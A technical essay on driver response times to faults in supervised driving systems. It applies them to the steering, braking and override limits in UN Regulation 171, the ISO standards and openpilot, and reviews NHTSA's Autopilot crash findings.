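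rate of accumulation = *k* × (looming seen − looming expected) − *m* + noise

The driver brakes when the accumulated evidence reaches 1. The gain *k* sets how strongly looming counts, and *m* stands for all other evidence for or against braking.

The model accounts for the effect of time budgets. From five earlier experiments on manual driving, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues estimated *k* at 2.7 and *m* at zero. Suppose an unexpected obstacle appears and the car closes on it at a constant speed. Without the noise, the driver in the equation brakes after 31% of the initial time to collision has passed. That is 1.5 seconds for an obstacle 5 seconds away and 3.1 seconds for one 10 seconds away. This increase of 0.31 seconds per extra second of time budget is close to the 0.27 in the review of takeover studies. Drivers in this model respond later to a distant obstacle because its image gives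 them less evidence each second, not because they choose to wait.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues then tested the model on silent failures of adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but not steering. In a moving simulator, 49 drivers followed a van at 100 km/h, first with ordinary cruise control, which never braked for them, and then with the adaptive version. The adaptive system normally slowed when the van did, but twice it failed to react. Drivers braked significantly later in these failures than with ordinary cruise control.

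One explanation is that drivers expect a certain amount of looming while the system brakes, and respond only to the excess. If so, failures are harder to spot in a system that habitually brakes late, because the first seconds of a failure look like normal operation. Another explanation is that monitoring lowers the driver's arousal, which reduces the gain. This explanation fitted the response times slightly better, but it needed an extra parameter and predicted a pattern across braking strengths that the experiment did not confirm. After the drive, 27 participants said they had realised something was wrong because the system did not handle the situation as they expected, which favours the first explanation. Nine had not noticed any failure.

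The US study by McDonald and colleagues tested silent failures at Level 2. Its 64 participants, none of whom had driven a car with such automation before, travelled at 105 km/h in a line of three simulated vehicles, one second apart. In some drives the vehicle ahead braked, and in others it changed lanes to reveal a stalled car 5 or 10 seconds away. Half the participants received an audible and visual takeover request. The other half received none, even though the experimenters had said the system would issue one at its limits.

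Median times were longer without the request in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. The severity of the event had a clear effect. The experimenters had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and concentrate on the drive, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that silent failures are harmless at Level 2. McDonald and colleagues call their findings a "best case scenario" for silent failures.

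They also fitted a looming model to the braking times and compared it with a single fixed distribution. The looming model matched the observed times more closely, but the comparison was within one experiment and did not test the model on new drivers. The looming model can also estimate how the times would change if the vehicle ahead braked harder, whereas a fixed distribution describes only the situation in which it was measured.

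### From an average to the 95th percentile

A design that allows only the average response time gives many drivers too little time. Response times have a long upper tail, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but some people take several times as long as others. Slow responses also cause most of the harm. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extremely rare delays, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that designers cannot determine how much time is safe from the averages in their study.

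If a study reports a mean and a standard deviation, a designer can estimate the tail by assuming a distribution. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which young drivers with no other task responded to an audible request in medium traffic. The mean was 3.32 seconds and the standard deviation 1.44. Assume that the times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal bell curve. The calculation has three steps:

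1. The variance of the logarithm is ln(1 + (1.44 ÷ 3.32)²) = 0.172, so its standard deviation is 0.415.
2. The mean of the logarithm is ln(3.32) − 0.172 ÷ 2 = 1.114.
3. The 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above that mean, at e^(1.114 + 1.645 × 0.415) = 6.0 seconds.

A car at 110 km/h travels 101 m in the mean response time and 184 m in 6.0 seconds. Under the same assumption, 42% of responses would be slower than the mean.

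The choice of distribution matters more at higher percentiles. At the 95th percentile, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 5.7 seconds, which is close to the lognormal figure. At the 99th percentile, it gives 6.7 seconds, while the lognormal gives 8.0. A small experiment contains hardly any responses that slow, so it cannot show which distribution is right.

These figures apply to a takeover request. For a silent steering failure, the designer can use the results of Mole and colleagues, who found that the time left before the car would leave the road, measured when the driver took over, roughly followed a normal distribution. Its overall standard deviation was about 30% of its mean. If the car would leave the road 4.7 seconds after the failure, drivers take over with a mean of 2.0 seconds left and a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds. The average response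 time is therefore 2.7 seconds, but the slowest 5% of responses take at least 3.7 seconds, leaving 1.0 second or less.

About 61% of the variation in that experiment was between responses by the same person, and about 35% was between people. Training or selecting drivers would therefore remove only some of the slowest responses, because a driver who is usually quick will sometimes be slow.

Published data can also leave out the slowest responses. McDonald and colleagues excluded 11 drives that ended in a crash from their analysis of 256. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported averages exclude participants who never reacted. A designer using such data should count these cases as failures to respond in time, or the estimated response-time percentile will be too low. A test's pass criteria should limit the remaining share of late responses.

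### What experiments leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage dangerous faults, but participants know that they cannot be hurt and may feel less need to hurry. A simulator that does not move also lacks a cue that drivers have on the road, where they might feel a steering fault before seeing it. Simulator times could therefore be too long or too short. Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds. That is much shorter than the 2.72 seconds of the meta-analysis, but the situations were different and the drivers quite possibly were too, so the comparison does not show that simulator times are a safe overestimate.

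Participants in experiments also tend to expect trouble. Those in Mole and colleagues' study had been told to make sure the car stayed on the road, and they had no traffic to watch and few visual distractions. Neither experiment could measure the loss of vigilance over long drives, because the failures in Mole and colleagues' study came within seconds and the event in the US study came after five miles, less than five minutes at that speed.

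Repetition makes people respond even faster. In the meta-analysis, drivers responded 1 second sooner the second time they had to take over than the first. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found the same tendency in silent failures, where drivers braked sooner in the second failure than the first. Each participant in Mole and colleagues' experiment went through 192 trials, all of which contained a steering error, though some errors were negligible.

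Mole and colleagues estimated what would happen if surprise delayed drivers' responses by that extra second. They considered a car that stops turning in a bend and runs straight on. The centre of the car would leave the lane after 1.6 seconds on a rural road at 97 km/h, or after 2.7 seconds on a motorway at 113 km/h. With the added second, their model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of such failures. The one-second figure comes mainly from takeover requests, so it may not apply exactly to silent failures, but even half a second would use up much of the margin on the rural road.

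An experimenter can surprise each driver only once, so a designer who wants to know how surprised drivers respond can use only the first failure each participant experiences, as Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues did when they fitted their models. An experiment with 49 drivers therefore yields only 49 such responses, which is enough to estimate an average but leaves just two or three beyond the 95th percentile.

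## Turning response time into limits on steering and braking

Because designers cannot make drivers respond faster, they can instead make faults develop more slowly. They usually do this with an actuator limit, a fixed cap on the steering, braking or acceleration that the system can apply, whatever its software commands. To judge a cap, designers assume the system has the worst fault the cap permits and calculate how much time the driver has to correct it.

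### The published limits

Paragraph 5.3.7.1.2 of UN Regulation 171 limits lane keeping in cars and vans to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ of jerk averaged over half a second. For buses and heavier goods vehicles, the acceleration limit is 2.5 m/s² and the jerk limit is the same.

Under paragraph 6.1.1, UNECE lets cars and vans exceed 3 m/s² on four conditions:

- The system shows the driver the situation, upcoming or under way, that may lead to the higher acceleration.
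- The system is not warning the driver about inattention.
- The car remains predictable and controllable.
- The car is not exceeding the speed limit that the system has determined for the road.

If any condition is no longer met, the system must have a strategy for keeping the car controllable. The paragraph sets no upper limit on acceleration and doesn't mention jerk, so the jerk limit appears to still apply.

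Both numbers appeared before the regulation in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), or ISO 11270, which makes the acceleration limit a requirement but the jerk limit only a recommendation. The standard covers lane keeping assistance, which ISO distinguishes from sustained steering in a draft revision. It also excludes roadworks and other places with temporary or irregular markings. A developer who applies it to a supervised driving system, as comma.ai does with openpilot, is using limits written for a related but different function.

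A lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² is more than most drivers choose on a motorway. ISO 22179 (ISO, 2009), a now-withdrawn standard for cruise control, used 2.0 to 2.3 m/s² for highway curves, based on how 95% of drivers take them.

UN Regulation 171 gives no general figure for braking or acceleration, but designers can take figures from ISO 15622, the adaptive cruise control standard (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2018). According to *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019), the standard's limit on braking falls from 5 m/s² at low speed to 3.5 m/s² at high speed, and its limit on acceleration falls from 4 to 2 m/s². *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives the limits on how quickly braking may build up, which are an average of 5 m/s³ below 18 km/h and 2.5 m/s³ above 72 km/h. ISO reports that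 a fourth edition of the standard is in draft.

### A steering fault at full strength

Take the motorway car again, centred in its lane with 0.8 m between its tyres and the line on each side. The road is straight, and the system suddenly steers left as hard as the limits allow. The lateral acceleration grows at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 3 m/s² after 0.6 seconds, then stays there. If *t* is the time in seconds since the fault began, the sideways travel in metres is:

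up to 0.6 s: 5*t*³ ÷ 6

after 0.6 s: 0.18 + 0.9 × (*t* − 0.6) + 1.5 × (*t* − 0.6)²

The car has moved sideways 0.18 m after 0.6 seconds, just under 0.8 m after 1 second and 4.4 m after 2 seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. The car's forward speed doesn't affect these figures, because the limits apply to sideways acceleration and jerk.

When the driver steers back, the car keeps moving left until the correction cancels its sideways speed. Suppose the correction immediately produces 3 m/s² of acceleration to the right. A car moving left at *v* metres per second then travels another *v*² ÷ 6 metres before it stops drifting.

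| Correction starts after | Sideways travel by then | Sideways speed by then | Furthest sideways travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0.2 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.3 m |
| 0.8 s | 0.4 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.8 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.8 m | 2.1 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.2 m | 3.6 m/s | 4.4 m |

To keep the tyre inside the line, the driver has to start correcting within about 0.8 seconds of the start of the fault. Steering back harder, with a correction of 5 m/s², extends this deadline only to 0.86 seconds. A correction that builds up gradually, as real ones do, must start sooner. If the driver changes the car's lateral acceleration at 10 m/s³, twice the rate allowed to the system, the deadline is about 0.55 seconds.

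Part of that time passes before the driver can notice anything. If the driver feels the push after 0.1 seconds, when it has reached 0.5 m/s², an immediate full correction has to follow within the next 0.7 seconds. The attentive driver who caught the one-degree drift took 0.8 seconds to respond, so with this fault that driver's tyre would go about 30 cm over the line.

That driver would still narrowly miss a car in the middle of the next lane, 1.6 m away, because the deadline for avoiding it is 1.0 seconds. In the one-degree drift, the two cars took twice as long to touch as the tyre took to reach the line. Here the extra room adds only 0.2 seconds to the deadline, because the car keeps gaining sideways speed.

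The limits therefore suit an alert driver with both hands on the wheel, and leave even that driver no margin. In the most severe failures that Mole and colleagues tested, drivers who expected trouble and had their hands on the wheel took 1.1 seconds on average to respond. A driver who took that long here would let the car move 2 m sideways, far enough to hit the neighbouring car, although people do respond faster to a sharper fault.

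Tighter limits alone cannot realistically protect a driver who reacts slowly. To give the driver 2 seconds to respond in this example, the jerk limit would have to be about 0.5 m/s³, a tenth of what UNECE permits. The car would then need about 6 seconds to build up the lateral acceleration for a 3 m/s² bend.

This matters more as hands-free systems spread. An adopted series of amendments to UN Regulation 171 allows systems to omit the request to put hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN R171* (2024). Unless the manufacturer sets tighter limits for hands-free driving, the driver has to reach for the wheel within the same 0.8 seconds.

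A further series followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). While UNECE's members were discussing the draft, Norway's representative objected that its extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one, which does not answer the question about evidence.

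### openpilot's 0.9 seconds and the averaging of jerk

The calculation above gives 1.1 seconds for a sideways movement of 1 m, while *Safety* gives 0.9 seconds. The difference comes from how quickly the acceleration builds up. If the car reached its full sideways acceleration instantly and held it, it would move 1 m in 0.82 seconds at 3 m/s² and in 0.89 seconds at 2.5 m/s².

comma.ai does not publish a derivation, but the second figure fits a literal reading of the jerk limit. An average of 5 m/s³ over half a second means that the acceleration may change by up to 2.5 m/s² in any half-second. The limit does not restrict how that change is spread within the half-second. A system could jump straight to 2.5 m/s², wait half a second, step up to 3 m/s² and still comply. The car would then move 1 m in 0.88 seconds.

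On this reading, the driver's deadline for staying in the lane falls from 0.80 to 0.58 seconds. A real car cannot reach 2.5 m/s² instantly, because its steering and tyres take time to respond, so the true deadline is between these two values. A designer counting on 0.8 seconds should limit the jerk at every instant, or average it over a much shorter time.

### Which limit gives the driver more time

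We can use the same method to compare different pairs of limits. In each row below, the car starts with 0.8 m of clearance, and the driver's correction immediately produces an acceleration of 3 m/s² in the opposite direction.

| Acceleration limit | Jerk limit | Tyre reaches the line | Latest start of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | none | 0.73 s | 0.52 s |
| 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | 1.01 s | 0.80 s |
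| 3 m/s² | 2.5 m/s³ | 1.24 s | 1.05 s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | 1.18 s | 0.99 s |
| 4 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | 0.99 s | 0.79 s |

Raising the lateral acceleration limit from 3 to 4 m/s² barely changes how far the car moves sideways if the driver responds quickly. When acceleration builds at 5 m/s³, it does not pass 3 m/s² until 0.6 seconds after the fault, when a quick driver is about to respond. If a slow driver starts correcting after 1.5 seconds, however, the car moves 5.8 m sideways instead of 4.4 m. This difference supports UNECE's decision to allow more than 3 m/s² only when the system is not warning the driver about inattention.

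Halving the jerk limit gives the driver slightly more time than halving the acceleration limit, and usually restricts the system less. Motorway bends tend to tighten gradually, so a car seldom needs a jerk of 5 m/s³ to follow one. With an acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s², however, a car at 110 km/h could not follow any bend with a radius below about 620 m. A low jerk limit does make the system slower to correct the car's course after a gust of wind or a rut in the road.

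### When the steering stops in a bend

Limits on how the system may steer and brake give no protection when it stops steering. A bend is therefore the hardest case for comma.ai's claim, in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, that doing nothing is always safe.

Suppose the car is following a bend that requires a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², which at 110 km/h means a radius of about 310 m. The steering fails and the front wheels straighten at once. The car runs straight on while the lane curves away, so relative to the lane it accelerates towards the outside of the bend at 3 m/s². The tyre reaches the line after 0.73 seconds.

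The correction is also harder than on a straight road. The driver has to supply the 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration that the bend needs, plus more to stop the car drifting outwards. If the driver manages 6 m/s² in total, which is very hard cornering, the correction has to start within 0.52 seconds. At 5 m/s², the limit is 0.46 seconds.

Sudden loss of steering in this bend therefore leaves the driver less time than a full-strength steering fault on a straight road, where the jerk limit makes the fault build up gradually. If the steering faded at 5 m/s³ instead of vanishing, the car would leave its lane exactly as in the straight-road case, and a driver who can correct at 6 m/s² would again have 0.8 seconds. Drivers with their hands on the wheel may do a little better, because they can feel it unwinding and resist it.

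UN Regulation 171 requires a system that detects a failure to reduce its assistance gradually if it is safe to do so. If the system reaches its limits, the driver is not steering and a front tyre starts to cross the line, the system must keep helping as far as it can to avoid a sudden loss of steering support. It must also warn the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. ISO 11270 likewise requires lane keeping to fade out smoothly.

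UNECE does not specify how long the withdrawal should take. If the steering in the example fades evenly over 2 seconds, the driver has to start correcting within 1.3 seconds, again assuming a correction 3 m/s² stronger than the bend requires. Fading over 4 seconds extends the deadline only to 1.7 seconds, because the car still starts to leave its path immediately. Holding the full steering for a second before fading it would be better, because it would extend the deadline by a full second. But the system can do this only if it can still track the lane and drive the steering motor.

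If the motor loses power, the system cannot fade out its steering gradually. It can still protect the driver by entering the bend more slowly, and UNECE requires systems to be able to adapt their speed to the curvature of the road. On a curve with a 190 m radius, slowing from 86 to 70 km/h reduces the lateral acceleration from 3 to 2 m/s². This extends the driver's deadline after a sudden loss of steering from 0.52 to 0.69 seconds.

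For a fail-passive system, "doing nothing" should therefore mean adding no new steering and releasing the existing steering gradually. The distinction also affects how a safety layer treats a steering command above the limit. Trimming the command to the limit keeps the car turning, but blocking it altogether in the middle of a bend may take away steering the car needs.

### False braking and the car behind

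When a system brakes for an obstacle that is not there, the main immediate danger is that a vehicle behind will hit the car. Suppose the car is travelling at 110 km/h and brakes at the ISO 15622 limit of 3.5 m/s². If it brakes at full strength from the start, it loses 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) in 1.5 seconds. If the braking builds up at 2.5 m/s³, it reaches full strength after 1.4 seconds, and the car loses only 2.8 m/s in the first 1.5 seconds.

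A car following half a second behind has a gap of 15 m. Suppose the supervising driver stops the false braking after 1.5 seconds and holds the lower speed. The driver behind begins to brake 2 seconds after the false braking starts, also at 3.5 m/s², and continues until the speeds match. The gap shrinks by 10.5 m if the false braking is sudden, leaving less than 5 m, and by 3.9 m if it is gradual, leaving 11 m.

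The jerk limit gives this protection only at the start of braking. Once braking reaches full strength, the car loses speed as fast as it would have without the limit, but 0.7 seconds later. If the driver takes 3 seconds to step in, the car loses 8 m/s with gradual braking and 10.5 m/s with sudden braking. Most drivers in Paula and colleagues' simulator failed to override unnecessary braking, so the designer should not assume that a 1.5-second response is typical.

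For braking caused by lane keeping, ISO 11270 limits the total loss of speed as well as the deceleration. The deceleration may never exceed 3 m/s², and if it exceeds 1 m/s², the braking may not slow the car by more than 5 m/s in total. A cap on the total loss of speed provides protection even if the driver never responds. Such a cap is harder to apply to adaptive cruise control, which must be able to slow the car by far more than 5 m/s when the traffic ahead stops.

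A hobbyist's notes on sunnypilot, a modified version of openpilot, raise doubts about whether openpilot keeps to the ISO figures when braking. batpilot's *How custom longitudinal tuning works for Hyundai/Kia/Genesis vehicles in sunnypilot* gives the braking jerk limit in unmodified openpilot as 5 m/s³ and describes it as too high at any speed above 18 km/h. At 5 m/s³, false braking would slow the motorway car by 4.0 m/s in 1.5 seconds, instead of 2.8 m/s. However, this limit is a software setting, and the notes include no measurements of how sharply the cars actually brake.

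Unwanted acceleration is most dangerous at low speed, where ISO 15622 permits the most acceleration. A car that wrongly moves off from a stop line at 4 m/s² travels 4.5 m in 1.5 seconds and reaches 22 km/h. That could take it onto a pedestrian crossing before the driver has pressed the brake. A low jerk limit would also help here, because the car covers most of that distance near the end of the 1.5 seconds.

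### What gentle braking costs

Limits that soften false braking also weaken real braking. Suppose the car at 110 km/h follows another vehicle one second behind, and that vehicle brakes to a stop at 7 m/s². The system responds at once, but only within its limits, so the driver has to take over and brake equally hard to avoid a collision. The latest moment for doing so depends on what the system has achieved by then:

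| What the system does first | Driver must brake at 7 m/s² within |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 s |
| Brakes at 3.5 m/s², building up at 2.5 m/s³ | 1.3 s |
| Brakes at 3.5 m/s² at once | 2.3 s |

In this example, the jerk limit that nearly halves the effect of false braking also gives the driver a full second less to respond when the danger is real. Which matters more depends on how often the system brakes wrongly and how often the traffic ahead brakes that hard. A designer can avoid some of this conflict by leaving sudden, hard braking to the car's mandatory automatic emergency braking. UN Regulation 171 defines an imminent collision as one that braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent.

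*Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) reports that when cars with limited braking follow one another, the limits can make the gap between them very large or very small. A car that has fallen behind may then exceed the speed of the car it is following. The researchers also changed the braking limit in openpilot and drove a real car towards a stopped one. With the larger limit, the car braked to a standstill. They attribute dangerously short gaps to a combination of delayed response, restricted braking and poor low-level control.

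The effect can grow along a line of cars if each brakes a little later and harder than the one in front. Engineers call a line "string stable" if such disturbances die out along it. The amendments to UN Regulation 171 that allow hands-off driving also add provisions on string stability.

Stopping for a stationary queue is more demanding still. From 110 km/h, a system limited to a deceleration of 3.5 m/s² and a jerk of 2.5 m/s³ needs about 155 m to stop. A driver braking at 8 m/s², which is possible on a dry road, needs 58 m from the moment the brakes take hold. ISO 15622 does not require adaptive cruise control to respond to stationary objects, so a car can meet the standard while leaving this task entirely to the driver.

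### Where to enforce the limits

Openpilot leaves enforcement to the panda because a limit is of little use if the fault that produces a dangerous command can also remove the limit. The panda runs code from comma.ai's *opendbc*, a library for communicating with many makes of car. At startup, the panda sends nothing to the car's internal network. Openpilot has to select a safety mode before any control message can pass, and comma.ai disables some modes in the released version, including one that would let every message through.

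The developers hold this code to stricter rules than the rest of the library. They test its logic separately for each supported variant of a car, and the tests must run every line. They also alter the code on purpose to see whether their checks for violations of MISRA C, a set of rules for critical software, catch the change. These tests can show that the code enforces its limits, but showing that a driver has enough time when the system steers at the limit requires the calculations above and trials with people.

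The motor in an electric power-steering unit has about one horsepower and can turn the wheel harder than the driver can, so an unlimited command could leave the driver unable to steer. Manufacturers give driver-assistance systems a separate set of steering commands with limits on torque, or turning force. comma.ai instructs developers to use only these commands and to stay within the manufacturer's limits.

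Torque limits usually vary with speed, because turning the wheels by the same angle has very different effects at different speeds. At 8 km/h, a car with 2.8 m between its axles and its front wheels turned by 10 degrees follows a circle with a radius of 16 m, and its lateral acceleration is 0.3 m/s². At 110 km/h, the same circle would require almost 60 m/s², several times what the tyres can provide, so the car would slide or roll over.

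Parking takes the most steering torque, because the tyres twist against the road while barely rolling. A torque limit high enough for parking is far too high for a motorway, so the steering unit has to lower the limit as the car speeds up.

The steering unit can limit torque to suit the car's speed only if it receives the true speed. Many cars have a parking mode that permits high torque, and a hobbyist can get that torque on the motorway by sending the steering unit a false speed of 5 mph. comma.ai tried this in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, and when the testers injected steering commands, one of them thought the car was going to flip. The company concluded that the steering could send a car off the road or overturn it before even an attentive driver could react. The test was informal and has no published measurements, but the arithmetic above leads to the same conclusion.

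comma.ai also concluded that no safety code outside the steering unit could make the method safe. Such code would have to use the car's steering-angle sensor to measure how fast the wheel was turning, and the manufacturer did not design that sensor for a safety-critical task. The steering unit can calculate the speed of the wheel from the way it drives its own motor. A designer choosing where to put a limit should therefore find out which component can reliably measure the quantity to be limited.

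The layers also cover different errors. The steering unit limits torque, but the sideways acceleration that a given torque produces depends on the tyres, the slope of the road and the wind. A car can stay within its torque limit and still exceed 3 m/s², so the designer has to measure the resulting motion in the car itself, at several speeds and with the lightest steering it is likely to have.

### Sharp turns and evasive action

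A limit of 3 m/s² rarely hinders a car in town. It can turn at a junction on a radius of 12 m at up to 22 km/h without exceeding the limit. On a country road, the car has to slow down for tight bends or run wide, as the production cars that Paula and colleagues drove sometimes did. Slowing down is better for the supervising driver. For the 190 m curve, slowing from 100 to 86 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2 seconds and about 50 m. This may annoy drivers behind, and UNECE gives disturbance to traffic as its example of a reason to exceed 3 m/s².

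AVERE, the European association for electric mobility, sought a higher limit in UN Regulation 79, the older regulation on steering. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, a 2020 version of its proposal would have allowed 4 m/s² up to 60 km/h, falling steadily to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h. The higher limit would not have applied in heavy rain or at air temperatures of 4 °C or below.

When AVERE presented a revised proposal in 2021, France, the United Kingdom and the European Commission supported it. The Netherlands opposed it because it could lead drivers to confuse modes and rely too heavily on the system. The working group put the proposal on hold, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

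The calculations give the proposal some support, since a limit of 4 m/s² leaves an alert driver with only 0.01 seconds less as long as the jerk limit stays at 5 m/s³. But they also support the Dutch objection, because the higher limit does the most harm when the driver reacts slowly, which is more likely when the driver relies on the system.

A simple safety layer also has no information about the lane, so it cannot allow 4 m/s² in real bends and forbid it on straight roads. It must either allow 4 m/s² everywhere or rely on the perception software, whose errors it is meant to contain. AVERE's conditions avoid part of this problem because they depend on speed, temperature and rain, which a car can measure without recognising the lane.

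The limits also rule out most evasive steering, such as the swerve around the lorry's lost wheel. With sideways jerk limited to 5 m/s³ and sideways acceleration to 3 m/s², a car takes 1.4 seconds to move 2 m sideways, and at 110 km/h it covers 44 m in that time. It is still moving sideways at more than 3 m/s and needs more time and space to straighten. If an obstacle is closer than 44 m, the system can only brake. The driver can still swerve as hard as the tyres allow, because the limits apply only to the system's commands.

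## Letting the driver start, override and end automated control

Limits on steering and braking give the driver time to correct a fault, but the driver also needs a reliable way to take control. The system should start only when the driver intends it to, and the driver should be able to override it with little effort and switch it off at any time. After each of these actions, the driver needs to know which driving tasks the car is still performing.

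### From off to active

In UN Regulation 171, UNECE distinguishes two main modes, off and on. A system in off mode cannot assist the driver. In on mode, the driver has asked for assistance, and the system is either active, producing steering or speed commands, or on stand-by. A system on stand-by may be ready to start or outside its limits, for example on a road whose markings it cannot detect. The system may stay active during an override as long as the driver's input takes priority, so an override is not a separate mode.

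| Change | Who can cause it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Off to on | Driver | A deliberate action |
| Stand-by to active | System | All preconditions met |
| Active to overridden | Driver | Steering, or braking or accelerating harder than the system |
| Overridden to active | Driver or system | Depends on which control the driver used |
| Active to stand-by | System | A limit reached or a precondition lost |
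| On to off | Driver or system | The driver's command at any time, or a failure of the whole system |

The system must be off each time someone starts the car, so that nobody sets off with assistance an earlier driver left on. It can become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the system can monitor the driver's attention. It must not have detected a safety-relevant failure or a condition outside its limits. The car's other required safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, must also be working.

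Once these conditions are met, the system can start steering without a second action by the driver. Someone who switches it on where the lane markings are faint may feel the wheel start to move a kilometre later. UNECE allows manufacturers to prevent this by requiring a confirming press before the system becomes active. It is more dangerous for a driver to press the button and relax while the system is still on stand-by, because nobody is steering. The car must therefore show whether the system is active or on stand-by, and manufacturers must prevent the system from switching rapidly between the two.

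When the driver switches the system off, the car must not switch to another system that keeps it moving, such as adaptive cruise control. If emergency braking has brought the car to a standstill, the system must not resume speed control without input from the driver.

These rules come from the 2024 text. A first series of amendments has been binding since 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025). A further proposal in May 2026 to amend the original text would have clarified the rule that the system starts in off mode. GlobalAutoRegs lists no change to the paragraphs on overriding in that proposal.

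### What the pedals and the steering wheel do

A driver can override the system's speed control by braking or accelerating harder than the system does. After the driver overrides it by braking, the system may not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action. After the driver overrides it by accelerating, the system resumes control by itself and returns to its current maximum speed, which comes from the driver's setting or from the speed limit the system has determined for the road.

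The difference makes sense because a driver who brakes has probably seen something that the system missed, and automatically returning to the set speed would accelerate the car towards it. A driver who presses the accelerator may only want to overcome a hesitation by the system, and will expect the car to resume keeping its distance from the traffic ahead once they lift their foot.

Turning the wheel overrides the steering assistance. UNECE lets the system tolerate minor corrections, such as steering round a pothole, but does not specify whether or when the assistance should return after a larger one. The manufacturer has to decide this, and the choice has contributed to crashes.

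Pressing the accelerator can also end the automated steering, because the system is not allowed to assist above the country's highest speed limit. The manufacturer must keep this transition controllable, for instance by having the system continue to steer while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

### Fifty newtons at the rim

The steering effort needed to override the system may not exceed 50 N, roughly the weight of 5 kg. This is a force at the rim of the steering wheel, so the torque depends on the size of the wheel. For a car's wheel with a radius of 0.19 m:

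50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 N m

On a lorry's wheel with a radius of 0.225 m, the same force gives 11.3 N m.

An earlier draft of the UN steering rules asked manufacturers to suppress "excessive intervention" so that the driver could still steer, but it set no numerical limit. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), the carmakers' association OICA proposed objective thresholds instead. An inspector can check these with a force gauge, without having to argue over what counts as "excessive".

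The ceiling limits the force needed to override the system, but not how long the system can take to yield. A system that took 0.2 seconds to recognise an override would take up a quarter of the 0.8 seconds a driver has to correct a full-strength steering fault on a straight motorway. The ceiling is also the same whether the driver has both hands on the wheel, and has to supply 25 N with each, or has just grabbed it with one hand.

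There is no minimum either, although an override that is too easy is also dangerous. A hand hanging from one side of the rim with a weight of 1 kg applies about 1.9 N m. If the system treats that as an override, a driver with a tired arm can switch off the automated steering by accident. If the system ignores anything below 9 N m, drivers will find it exhausting to correct and may stop trying. The torque caps on the steering motor, covered in the previous section, limit how hard the system can push, but the designer must choose separately how much driver torque counts as a decision to take over.

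### A single switch in openpilot

comma.ai made a simpler choice. Openpilot's control of the car depends on a single variable in the panda, "controls_allowed", which the driver clears by pressing the brake. According to *opendbc*, the variable allows or blocks only a subset of messages, so it acts as a gate on commands to the car and not on all communication.

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes a version in which pressing the accelerator also clears the variable. Developers can change this with a setting, since General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot both let the driver accelerate without ending assistance. The post does not list turning the steering wheel as an action that clears the variable. A driver who steers against openpilot relies on the limits that keep the steering motor weak enough to overpower.

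A single switch for automated steering and speed control is easy to test and explain, because one press of the brake turns both off. In a bend, however, the driver loses the automated steering on braking. In the 3 m/s² bend worked through earlier, that leaves about half a second to start steering. A driver with both hands on the wheel will probably manage, but one driving hands-free might not. Under UN Regulation 171, the brake must override the speed control but need not override the steering, so the car can keep following the bend while the driver slows it.

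If pressing the accelerator clears the variable, a similar problem occurs during false braking. A driver who presses it to stop the car from slowing in front of a lorry must take over the steering at the same moment. This is a good reason to let the accelerator override only speed control.

### Cancelling or suspending after an override

Tesla's Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with a steering function, Autosteer. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off, but the cruise control maintained the car's speed. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 111 of them, the driver appeared to have cancelled Autosteer inadvertently or without knowing it.

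The investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 153 m in 5 seconds. None of the 111 crashes was fatal. In most of them, the car drifted out of its lane and left the road.

This is mode confusion, in which a driver acts on a mistaken belief about what the system is doing. It is especially likely when automated steering ends but speed control continues, because the car still feels as if it is driving itself. If the cruise control had also ended, the car would have started to slow, and the driver might have noticed.

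The 111 crashes can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because nobody knows how many drivers cancelled the automated steering by accident and then took over without crashing, and Tesla largely receives data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA attributes the crashes to inattention combined with the design, so a driver who was watching the road would often have caught the drift. But a supervised driving system has to allow for some inattention, and this design let a nudge of the wheel silently cancel the automated steering.

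Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if they succeeded. NHTSA concluded that this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The systems it tested from other manufacturers suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then reactivated it automatically. Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot in December 2023, with a remedy meant partly to reduce mode confusion. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was effective, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024).

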